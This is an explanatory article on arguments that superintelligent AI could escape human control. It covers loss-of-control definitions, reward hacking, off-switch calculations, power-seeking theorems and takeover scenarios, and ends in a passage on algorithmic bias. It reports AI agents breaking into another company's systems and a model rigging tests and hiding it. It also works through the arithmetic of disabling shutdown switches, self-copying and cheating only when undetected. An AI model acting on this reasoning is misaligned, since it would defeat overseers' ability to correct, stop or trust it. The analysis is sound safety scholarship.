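# Superintelligent AI taking control from humans: the argument and how it is presented to the public

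## What losing control of a superintelligent AI means

On 5 May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told PBS NewsHour, American public television's evening news programme, that he wanted to talk about one danger of artificial intelligence (AI), "the risk of super intelligent A.I. taking over control from people". In the interview, published by Bennett and Cuevas as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said that many others were already talking about the other risks he had just listed, which included bias, discrimination, fake news and unemployment. Hinton had announced that week that he was leaving Google, and he later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his research on AI.

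Decades ago, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all important figures in early computing, raised the concern that humans could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes this history. Recent gains in AI capabilities have revived the concern. But people use "losing control" for very different events, from a program that keeps running for an afternoon after a stop command to the end of human government, which causes some of the disagreement about whether it could happen.

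### Training, agents and alignment

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the computer must do. If a bank's program charges the wrong fee, someone can look for the faulty line and correct it. Developers of modern AI models instead build a network of simple processing units, loosely modelled on neurons in the brain, with connections whose strengths, called "weights", can be adjusted. They run examples through the network, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights a little so that the next attempt comes out better. For a leading model, this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Nobody writes the rule the finished model uses to recognise a face or continue a sentence; it is contained somewhere in the weights.

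In a second stage, developers refine the result through reinforcement learning. They set up a score, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high one. The score may come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check on whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers therefore choose the examples and the scoring, but they cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results, according to Bengio and colleagues. Much of the argument about control starts from this fact.

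A chatbot answers when asked, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as code or the internet. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes agents as software that can perform tasks independently on a user's behalf. Both may use the same model, but an agent has software around the model that gives it a memory, a browser and perhaps a payment account, and lets it go on to the next step without waiting for a person. If a hospital wanted to keep its wards in stock, a chatbot could tell the staff which supplier has the cheapest surgical gloves, while an agent could check the stockroom records every night, compare suppliers, place the orders and pay for them.

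Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Developers, users and the wider public may want different things, so it matters whose intentions are meant. Misalignment can arise when the score used to train a system is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended shortcut like this to a good score.

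It can also arise when the score was fine but the model learned the wrong goal from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin, and nobody could have told this from its training score because both goals led to the same behavior.

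A misaligned system can still be under human control. For example, an early version of a well-known chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. Nobody had intended that output, but the company could still change the chatbot or take it offline.

### Superintelligence

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of such systems, similarly defines superintelligence in its petition as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

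Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. The institute's "all humans" could mean each person taken singly or everyone working together. The second is a much higher standard, since no individual can design a modern chip or run a central bank alone. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News the example of a single AI, or a massive cluster of them, smarter than all eight billion people combined, which would meet even the higher standard. As in the cluster example, a superintelligence could be many systems working together, none of which would meet the definition by itself.

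No superintelligent AI exists yet, and the experts CBS News interviewed in September 2026 disagreed about how far off it is. Tegmark thought people were getting close to "being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. This is hard to judge partly because AI abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that leading systems could win gold medals in mathematics competitions but still miscount the objects in a picture. A system might therefore surpass every person at breaking into computers or at persuasion, which would matter a great deal for control, long before it did so at "essentially all" tasks. That is probably why the main definitions of losing control do not mention superintelligence.

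### Three definitions of losing control

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the brief's definition of loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...". Because of the word "reliably", the definition covers an agent that usually obeys the stop command but can't be counted on to do so. It sets no minimum duration or level of damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to use much the same test. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes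 its wording, in which people lose the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had said "no clear path to regaining control". If the only remedy were to shut down a country's data centres for a month, the path would be clear but ruinous, so the new wording would cover the case and the old one arguably would not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency planning, adopts the new wording because it reserves the term for catastrophes and leaves lesser failures to other procedures. People could still disagree about what counts as extremely costly, and to whom.

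Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, set a still higher threshold in a November 2026 lecture, where he defined an AI takeover, the extreme form of loss of control. In the text he and Wiblin published, a takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots". He added that an ordinary person, or the president of the United States, would have as little hope of stopping these systems as one private citizen would have of stopping the US military.

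The hospital's purchasing agent shows how much the three definitions differ. Suppose it copies itself to a rented server and keeps ordering after the staff switch off the original. Two days later the hosting company finds the copy and deletes it. The hospital lost control by the UN panel's definition, because its staff could not stop the agent for two days. It did not lose control by the definition in Bengio and colleagues' safety report, because getting control back took little more than a phone call. Now suppose instead that the copies spread through the computers of hospitals and suppliers across the country, and that removing them means halting medical deliveries for weeks. This meets the safety report's definition too. It is still far from a takeover, because the government, the courts and the army continue to decide what happens, including whether to halt the deliveries. Christiano's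 definition would apply only if none of them could overrule the systems any more.

Alternatively, the agent might never disobey anyone. Over ten years the hospital lets its buyers go, its suppliers come to deal only with other agents, and eventually nobody knows how to run the wards without the system. This is gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions piece by piece until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such passive ceding of control in its definition. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control and set it aside, covering parts of it in a separate chapter on human autonomy. The UN panel's wording is harder to apply here, because the staff can still give the agent orders and it still carries them out, but they no longer have any practical way of doing without it. Christiano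 describes an end state without specifying how it comes about, so a world that gradually came to obey its AI systems would seem to count, provided those systems were pursuing goals of their own and nobody could reverse the arrangement.

The evidence can show different things depending on which definition of "loss of control" a speaker uses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that tracks reports of loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. That figure will seem absurd to a reader who uses the safety report's definition, but may not to one who uses the UN panel's.

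### Error, misuse, loss of control and takeover

If the purchasing agent misreads a record and orders ten thousand boxes of gloves when the ward needed one thousand, it has made an error. Errors can be serious, and in medicine even fatal, but the usual remedy is a more competent system. If the agent is misaligned, meaning that it has come to pursue something other than what the hospital wants, that remedy can backfire. According to the UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, better planning and problem-solving can strengthen the unwanted behaviour, because the system then pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

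Misuse also differs from loss of control, because the system does what somebody tells it to do. A thief who gets into the hospital's account and has the agent send money abroad has not lost control of it. On these definitions, a government or company that used an obedient superintelligence to rule over everybody else would not have lost control either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that even if AI companies succeed in controlling their systems, the result would be an extreme concentration of power in "a tiny handful of people". That would be a disaster for most of humanity, but those people would still control the systems. Misuse can become loss of control, though, if someone deliberately instructs an AI system to escape oversight or releases one that nobody can recall.

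If people lose control of a single AI system, like the agent on its rented server, the rest of society can still respond. The hosting company can delete the copy, the police can investigate and the legislature can change the law. In a takeover, society loses that ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was referring to a takeover when he asked an audience in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", according to the Hindustan Times.

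Takeover and extinction are also different, although warnings often treat them as the same. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he believes a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived. The usual definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

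### Why the claim needs neither consciousness nor hatred

When Hinton described the risk on PBS, his interviewer asked whether an AI would need some form of sentience to want control. Hinton set the question aside ("Let's not get confused with the issue of sentience") and answered with an example about goals. Bengio and colleagues are more formal but also leave sentience out. They define the abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether the system has experiences.

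"Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves tend towards checkmate, and when an opponent blocks one line it finds another. An observer can predict that it will take an undefended queen without knowing whether it feels anything. If the purchasing agent similarly found a way round a shutdown, because it could not order gloves while switched off, the hospital would have the same problem whether or not the agent was conscious.

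For much the same reason, the argument also applies to a system that does not hate people, if its goal conflicts with what they want and it has enough ability to get its way and the access to use that ability. The hospital's agent has no grudge against anyone in any version of the story. In the real incident at Hugging Face, models taking part in a cybersecurity test went looking for the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, they were likely not acting out of malice.

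Hinton, Christiano, Russell and others argue that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and end up making the decisions people make now, and that preventing this is urgent. Other experts argue that such warnings distract from the damage AI already does through discrimination, fraud and misinformation, and that dealing with this damage should come first. Some think the takeover argument fails, either because AI systems will never develop the abilities needed to take control or because people will detect and stop dangerous behaviour in time.

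## The case that a smarter-than-human AI would escape control

Hinton, Russell and Christiano reach this conclusion by much the same route as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, who set out their version in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree about how likely a takeover is and about what to do, but their arguments share five premises:

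1. Companies will build AI systems that are much more capable than people and that pursue goals.
2. Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. For most goals, an agent does better if it has more control over its surroundings and if nobody can switch it off.
4. A system much more capable than people could get that control.
5. People may have no chance to correct an early failure.

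The argument needs all five premises. If training reliably produced the intended goals, a very capable system would simply be very useful. If people could always correct an early failure, they could learn from it as aircraft makers learn from crashes.

### Why companies would build such systems

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing obvious stops AI progress at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can add memory to a computer far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. Within a year, AI programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

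Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Most work is not like that, so success at Go is weak evidence that an AI could run a hospital. Christiano sees similar jumps in more ordinary work, though. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. A year earlier, AI systems had done acceptable work on fewer than 2% of them, and by November 2026 they did so on around 40%.

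The argument also requires the systems to pursue goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presented his version of the argument at Harvard in 2022, when he worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought companies would build agents mainly because agents are useful. People want AI to run companies and act as personal assistants, and both jobs involve making plans and understanding how the world will respond to them. This was a forecast when he presented it, but companies now sell agents.

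### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers the objection that a system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to know that it shouldn't.

For example, a chess program's programmers could reverse its scoring so that it tries to get itself checkmated. It would search just as many moves ahead and be as skilled at losing as it had been at winning, and nothing in the search would push it back towards its old aim. Similarly, a superintelligent version of the hospital's purchasing agent could fully understand that the staff did not want a million boxes of gloves. That understanding would help it predict what they would do, but would not by itself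 make it cancel the order. Hinton made the same point in Toronto in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

The thesis is only about what is possible. It means developers can't rely on intelligence to produce good behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect bad goals, because developers choose the training and might choose training that works. So the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how training goes wrong.

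### How training could produce unwanted goals

The score used in training is a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what developers want. Carlsmith's example is human approval. If a person rates a piece of work ten out of ten, the work is probably good. But this proxy works only while the system is too weak to get the ten in other ways. A system much more capable than the person, and aiming for the ten, could deceive the person about what it did or change what the person likes. In the extreme case, Carlsmith says, it could seize the person's arm and force them to press the approval button.

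An AI could score perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal, as happened with the game agent that went to the coin's old position. Carlsmith's larger example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People nonetheless care about sex, food and status, and they use condoms even though this prevents them from passing on their genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on this mismatch. In their book they argue that developers grow an AI instead of designing it, so its goals will be odd by-products of training, related to what the developers rewarded but different from it. A weak system with such goals would look well behaved, because pleasing people would be its best available way to achieve them. A superintelligence would have better ways, and they think very few of those would leave room for people. In an interview with Mounk for the magazine *Persuasion*, Soares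 described users whose AI changed the tests on a programming problem instead of solving it. When they complained, it admitted the mistake, then did it again and tried to hide it. Soares concluded that the AI in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else anyway. These are anecdotes, and they fit a model that has learned to make tests pass at least as well as one with strange goals of its own.

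Christiano's main worry is a model that pursues results in this way. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects developers to train AI more and more on outcomes, because people will understand less and less of what it does. For example, if nobody at the hospital can follow the agent's reasons for choosing a supplier, the practical option is to let it choose and score it on how the purchase turns out.

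A model trained like this can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. Christiano lists increasingly serious ways to do so. The model might flatter the person who grades it, write code that makes the tests malfunction, falsify the logs, or take over the server where people would later look for evidence. In the most serious case, AI systems that had jointly disempowered humanity could keep their scores high because nobody could later lower them.

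Christiano did not expect systems to work through the list one step at a time, because people would catch most partial attempts and give them a low score. From those low scores, a model could learn to stop cheating, or it could learn to cheat only where nobody will find out. Christiano said in 2023 that he did not know which it would learn.

A small calculation shows how training could teach the second lesson. Suppose a model that works honestly scores one point half the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Cheating gains one point if it goes unnoticed and loses one point if evaluators catch it, which they do in four cases out of five. A model that always cheats averages −0.6, so the penalty makes constant cheating worse than honest work. But suppose the model can recognise the one case in five that evaluators will miss. If it cheats there and works honestly everywhere else, it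 averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which beats complete honesty. Training would then strengthen selective cheating, while to evaluators the model would appear to have stopped cheating altogether. Better detection shrinks this advantage only if it improves faster than the model's ability to tell when cheating will go unnoticed.

Christiano returned to this reasoning in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, on 9 November 2026. He called it peculiar that people should end up "in a conflict with the programs that we wrote", and traced the conflict to how models are scored in training. Models get a high reward for good results, which encourages them to cheat and then go to great lengths to cover it up, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example and asked what would happen if AI systems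 of 2028 failed in the same way.

Such systems might come to treat people as the largest obstacle to a high score and look for ways to make them less likely to interfere. Christiano said the systems would do better if they had already hacked whatever people rely on, or if fewer people were paying attention. In the introduction he and Christiano published with the lectures, Rob Wiblin says the summer's incident differed from an attempted takeover in two ways: the agents did not see people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

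Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, but he does not expect it to solve the problem. He told reporters that the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

If the trouble comes from badly designed scores, as he argues, better scoring should reduce it, and developers can check whether it does. But if any training leaves behind goals that nobody chose, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, better scoring would mostly improve how the system appears.

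### Why most goals make control useful

An unwanted goal could still be harmless. A system that cared only about collecting prime numbers, for example, does not sound like a threat. The argument therefore has to show why a system with almost any goal would seek control. The simplest case is a system that resists being switched off.

Suppose the purchasing agent's only goal is to keep the wards stocked for a year. Let *s* be the probability that it succeeds if nobody switches it off, and *q* the probability that somebody does. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − *q*) × *s*. If it disables the switch, its chance is *s*. The gain from disabling the switch is the difference between them:

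*s* − (1 − *q*) × *s* = *q* × *s*

If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding while it stays on (*s*) and a 20% chance of being switched off (*q*), it succeeds 72% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 90% of the time if it disables it, a gain of 18 percentage points. With a much harder goal, such as finding a new antibiotic, *s* might be 10%. If *q* is still 20%, disabling the switch raises the agent's chances from 8% to 10%. The goal affects the size of the gain, but the gain is above zero whenever the agent has some chance of succeeding and people have some chance of switching it off. As Russell says, in a line that Carlsmith quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the agent has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

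Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took explicit steps against it. These are instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its main goal. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it is now usually called instrumental convergence.

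The same arithmetic applies to Omohundro's other cases. If a larger budget would raise the agent's chance of stocking the wards from 90% to 95%, the budget is worth five percentage points to the agent. If the hospital plans to retrain the agent to cut costs instead of stocking the wards, the retrained agent will no longer work to keep them supplied with gloves, so retraining is about as bad for the agent's present goal as being switched off.

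The derivation makes several assumptions, each of which can fail. One is that the goal fails if the agent is switched off. If the staff would instead take over and succeed with probability *r*, the gain from disabling the switch becomes *q* × (*s* − *r*), so an agent that expects people to do the job better than it can should not disable the switch.

It also assumes that disabling the switch carries no risk and always works. Let *d* be the probability that the staff catch the agent in the attempt and shut it down permanently. Its chance of success if it tries is (1 − *d*) × *s*, so trying improves its chances only when *d* is smaller than *q*. If the staff would catch a clumsy agent half the time, trying cuts its chances from 72% to 45%. If they would catch a skilful agent one time in twenty, trying raises them to 85.5%. Both agents have the same goal, but only the skilful one has a reason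 to act against the staff. This is why people who accept the argument are only partly reassured by the good behaviour of today's systems.

A third assumption is that the agent cares about the whole year. An agent that cared only about the next five minutes would gain almost nothing from disabling the switch, because nobody is likely to use it in that time. Carlsmith considers such short-sighted systems safer but less useful, especially for long tasks, so companies have a reason not to build them.

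Russell has proposed giving up a fourth assumption, that the agent is certain of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, the agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the hospital would welcome a large order, an outcome worth 10, and a 30% chance that the order would be a disaster, worth −10. If the agent disables its switch and places the order, it can expect 7 − 3 = 4. If it leaves the switch working and the staff stop the order whenever it would be a disaster, it can expect 7. The agent therefore expects to do better if it leaves the switch working, because the staff know whether the order would be a disaster and the agent doesn't.

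This advantage disappears if the agent becomes certain about what people want, or if people often press the switch by mistake. Such an agent is also hard to build. When an audience member raised a similar approach in 2023, Christiano replied that it depends on what the system initially believes about human values and how it treats people's behaviour as evidence. A system that got either wrong could become confident in the wrong goal, and the original calculation would apply again.

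### The power-seeking theorem

The off-switch calculation covers one goal at a time, but in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to draw conclusions about goals in general. They used a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that yields the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions.

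Their theorem covers environments with certain symmetries, including many in which an agent can be shut down. In these environments, the optimal policies for most reward functions move towards states that keep more options open, because a larger set of options is more likely to include the one with the highest reward. For example, an agent might either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to the four final states, there are 24 possible assignments, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the three states that require staying on. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases. With 99 other states to choose from, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

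The theorem is a precise version of the claim that control is useful for most goals, but it does not show that a trained AI system will seek control. The most common objection is that the theorem is about optimal policies, and no large model is optimal. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, so a model that never tried disabling its off switch during training may never do so afterwards, even where that would earn more reward. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered this objection in a 2022 paper by extending the result to many non-optimal decision procedures.

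A bigger difficulty is that the "most" in the theorem counts every way of assigning the rewards equally, but developers do not pick a model's goals at random. They might reliably produce one of the six assignments, out of 24, in which shutdown is best, or a goal for which the question of shutdown never arises. Whether they do depends on training, so the theorem adds little to the argument for anyone who doubts that training goes wrong.

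### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, AI systems gain a decisive advantage over a short period and use it before people can respond. People who expect such speed usually argue that AI could take over the research that engineers at AI companies do now. Each improvement would then speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Christiano's second lecture was about this possibility. According to Infobae, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, and said his data deserved little confidence.

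In four years, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster, according to a speaker quoted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). They could break into computers, run campaigns of manipulation, design new weapons, and commandeer robots and other equipment. Their number matters as much as their intelligence, because a million copies of a good hacker could attack every hospital and power company in a country on the same day, while one brilliant hacker can attack only a few targets at a time.

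Christiano bases his scenario of how an AI takeover might start on his account of training. A system that pursues a high score first takes control of the computers that calculate the score. To keep the company from noticing or reversing this, it takes over more of the company. According to El Diario de Sonora's description of the lecture, it then spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and its control keeps growing until people are no longer in charge.

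Much depends on whether the system would keep extending its control. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi, who largely shares Christiano's worry, thinks many people will doubt this step and lists several ways the process could stop sooner. The system might get its reward and have no further use for the computers. It might decide the risk was too great, or people might notice while they could still fix the problem. Christiano's answer has to be that a score is only safe while nobody can change it, which gives a system reason to continue if it is sufficiently far-sighted, but not if it cares only about today's test.

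Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their book. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes its company's control, steals money, works through people who do not know what they are working for, and eventually releases an engineered disease. They claim to know that the AI would win but not how, much as one can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess champion without predicting the moves. In their view, even an AI that did not hate people would have two reasons to kill them: people use resources that it could use for something else, and they might build a rival superintelligence.

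Both stories assume that nobody stops the system early on. Most dangerous technologies become safer as people learn from accidents and make repairs, but Carlsmith argues that a misaligned AI, unlike a crashed plane or nuclear contamination, might try to prevent the clean-up. He therefore compares it to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain the further it spreads.

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky described the task as getting an unprecedented scientific and engineering challenge right "on the first critical try". Developers can make as many mistakes as they like with systems too weak to take over. But tests on those systems show only how an AI behaves when a takeover attempt would fail. The first test of how it behaves when an attempt would succeed comes when developers can no longer undo a mistake. In terms of the off-switch calculation, every earlier test takes place while *d*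 is larger than *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair by hand after launch.

Christiano has been more hopeful on this point. He said in 2023 that if reward hacking and deception are real problems, there will probably be clear experimental evidence of them in advance. But people might not use that warning well. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* suggests that the warning signs could be ambiguous and would arrive while companies had strong incentives to release powerful systems as fast as possible. Carlsmith doubts that even a clear warning would be enough. Pandemic experts have told him that governments' response to COVID-19 disappointed them.

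A company might release an AI system it knew to be dangerous because it would get the profit while the whole world shared the risk, and because it may lose its lead to another company if it waits. Carlsmith accepts that a manufacturer would soon recall a cleaning robot that killed its owner's cat on the first day, but in that case the owner bears the harm and can complain straight away. An AI system might also hide how dangerous it is. Waiting might not be safe either. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow*, that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that somebody would steal it.

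### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without any system attacking them. Christiano thinks a catastrophe would most likely come in a world that already depends on AI everywhere. He imagines AI systems designing and running factories and data centres, writing most software, making most trades and handling complicated lawsuits. In that world, very few people understand how any of this works. When an AI system misbehaves, other AI systems usually detect it, because people are too slow.

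Christiano does not regard this world as bad in itself. His optimistic scenarios all include a point at which the AI systems, acting together, could disempower humanity if they tried. But in those scenarios, people do not hand over so much until they have strong reasons to think the systems will not try.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence, because they can strike, resign, shop elsewhere or refuse military service, and it is part of why institutions serve them at all. If AI did the work more cheaply, institutions would need people less and have less reason to listen to them. These losses of influence would reinforce one another. A company that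 made its money with AI could use it to lobby for rules that favored AI-run companies, and a government that taxed those companies would depend less on its voters.

Competition may keep anyone from stopping this. Suppose the hospital's managers see the danger and keep their human buyers. Their costs stay high while other hospitals cut theirs, and after a few years they must replace their buyers too or close. The managers at each hospital make a reasonable decision, but most of them would have voted against the overall result.

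Russell described a related danger in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Every generation has had to learn how to run civilisation to keep it going. If machines can run it, people lose the most practical reason to learn, and after a generation or two they may no longer be able to take over again, even if the machines would let them.

This route needs fewer of the five premises, since it requires neither unwanted goals nor a system that seeks control. But it takes years and happens in public, so people have far more time to respond. Governments can forbid a hospital to dismiss its last human buyer, just as they already require airlines to keep pilots in the cockpit. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if competition, between countries as well as companies, would erode such rules.

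### Carlsmith's calculation

Christiano told his Toronto audience that no quantitative model exists for the probability of a takeover and that any number is a subjective opinion. He included his own estimate of a "coin flip", which applied only if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Carlsmith agrees that such numbers are subjective, but he broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability so that people who disagree with him can see which premises they disagree on.

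Carlsmith's estimates, made in April 2021, concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true.

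| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
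| The failure grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The probabilities are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the lowest ones have the most room to raise it. Someone certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 would raise the first figure to 100%, but this would increase the result only to 7.9%. Someone who was instead certain that aligned systems are much harder to build would raise the third figure from 40% to 100% and get 12.8%. A sceptic who accepted the other premises but put the chance of the failure spreading to the whole of humanity at 5% instead of 40% would get 0.6%.

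The speed of recent progress therefore affects this estimate less than views about training or about society's ability to contain a failure, though speed gets much of the attention. But the premises probably depend on each other. If such systems arrived in two years instead of forty, developers would have less time to learn how to align them and governments would have less time to prepare, so both 40% figures might rise.

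By the time of his Harvard talk in March 2022, Carlsmith had become more worried, especially about the four premises from incentives to the loss of all human power. He put the total at "something above 10%" but did not settle on new figures for the separate premises. Moderate increases in those four figures, for instance to 90%, 60%, 75% and 50%, would bring the total to 12.5%.

Carlsmith also had doubts about multiplying the premises' probabilities together. Someone unwilling to be very confident about anything will give each premise a middling probability, and each added premise lowers the product. Ten premises at 90% each come to only 35%, even though the person thinks every one is very likely. The six-step argument also leaves out any catastrophe that does not fit all six steps, and Carlsmith says the total should be raised to allow for these. Gradual loss of control is an obvious candidate,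 since people could hand over everything that matters without any single failure costing a trillion dollars.

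## The case for putting bias and discrimination first

Carlsmith's figures are estimates about things that have not happened. Several researchers who study AI's effects on people argue that companies and governments should first address the harms AI has already caused. The best known are Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's AI ethics team; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; the linguist Emily Bender; and Meredith Whittaker, who organised protests at Google against its military work and now runs the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the messaging app.

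The strongest form of this case can be made even if the takeover argument is correct. People have already lost jobs, benefits and liberty because of discriminatory systems, and those people can be found and compensated. A company built each system and someone chose to use it, so there is someone to sue, fine or regulate. Regulators can also require tests before a system is sold, or ban uses that fail them. A takeover has no victims yet, no defendant and no agreed remedy. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's departure from Google by saying that experts had warned for years about risks that were "real and here now".

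### How algorithmic bias arises

Suppose the hospital buys software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and the supplier trained it on 10,000 past applicants, of whom 9,000 were under 50. Training reduces the total number of mistakes, so a pattern that holds only for younger applicants counts nine times as much as one that holds only for older ones. The software might judge 97% of the younger group correctly and 77% of the older group. The supplier could then advertise an overall accuracy of 95%, which would hide the higher error rate for older applicants.

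More data will not help if the labels are biased. The software learns what a good applicant looks like from a record, perhaps of whom managers hired. If the managers turned away good older nurses, those nurses count as bad applicants in the record, and the software learns to rate similar applicants poorly. The label may also measure the wrong thing, as when an American hospital algorithm used past medical spending to measure illness.

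Deleting age, race and disability from the records does not solve this, because other details contain the same information. A graduation year reveals a person's age, and a gap in employment may reflect an illness. Applicants suing the software company Workday say its tools rely on such "proxy indicators", according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

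Even a system trained on good data can make different mistakes about different groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants but 23% of white ones as higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

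Both claims can be true. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who do, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the rate of false alarms among people who do not reoffend then has to be

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

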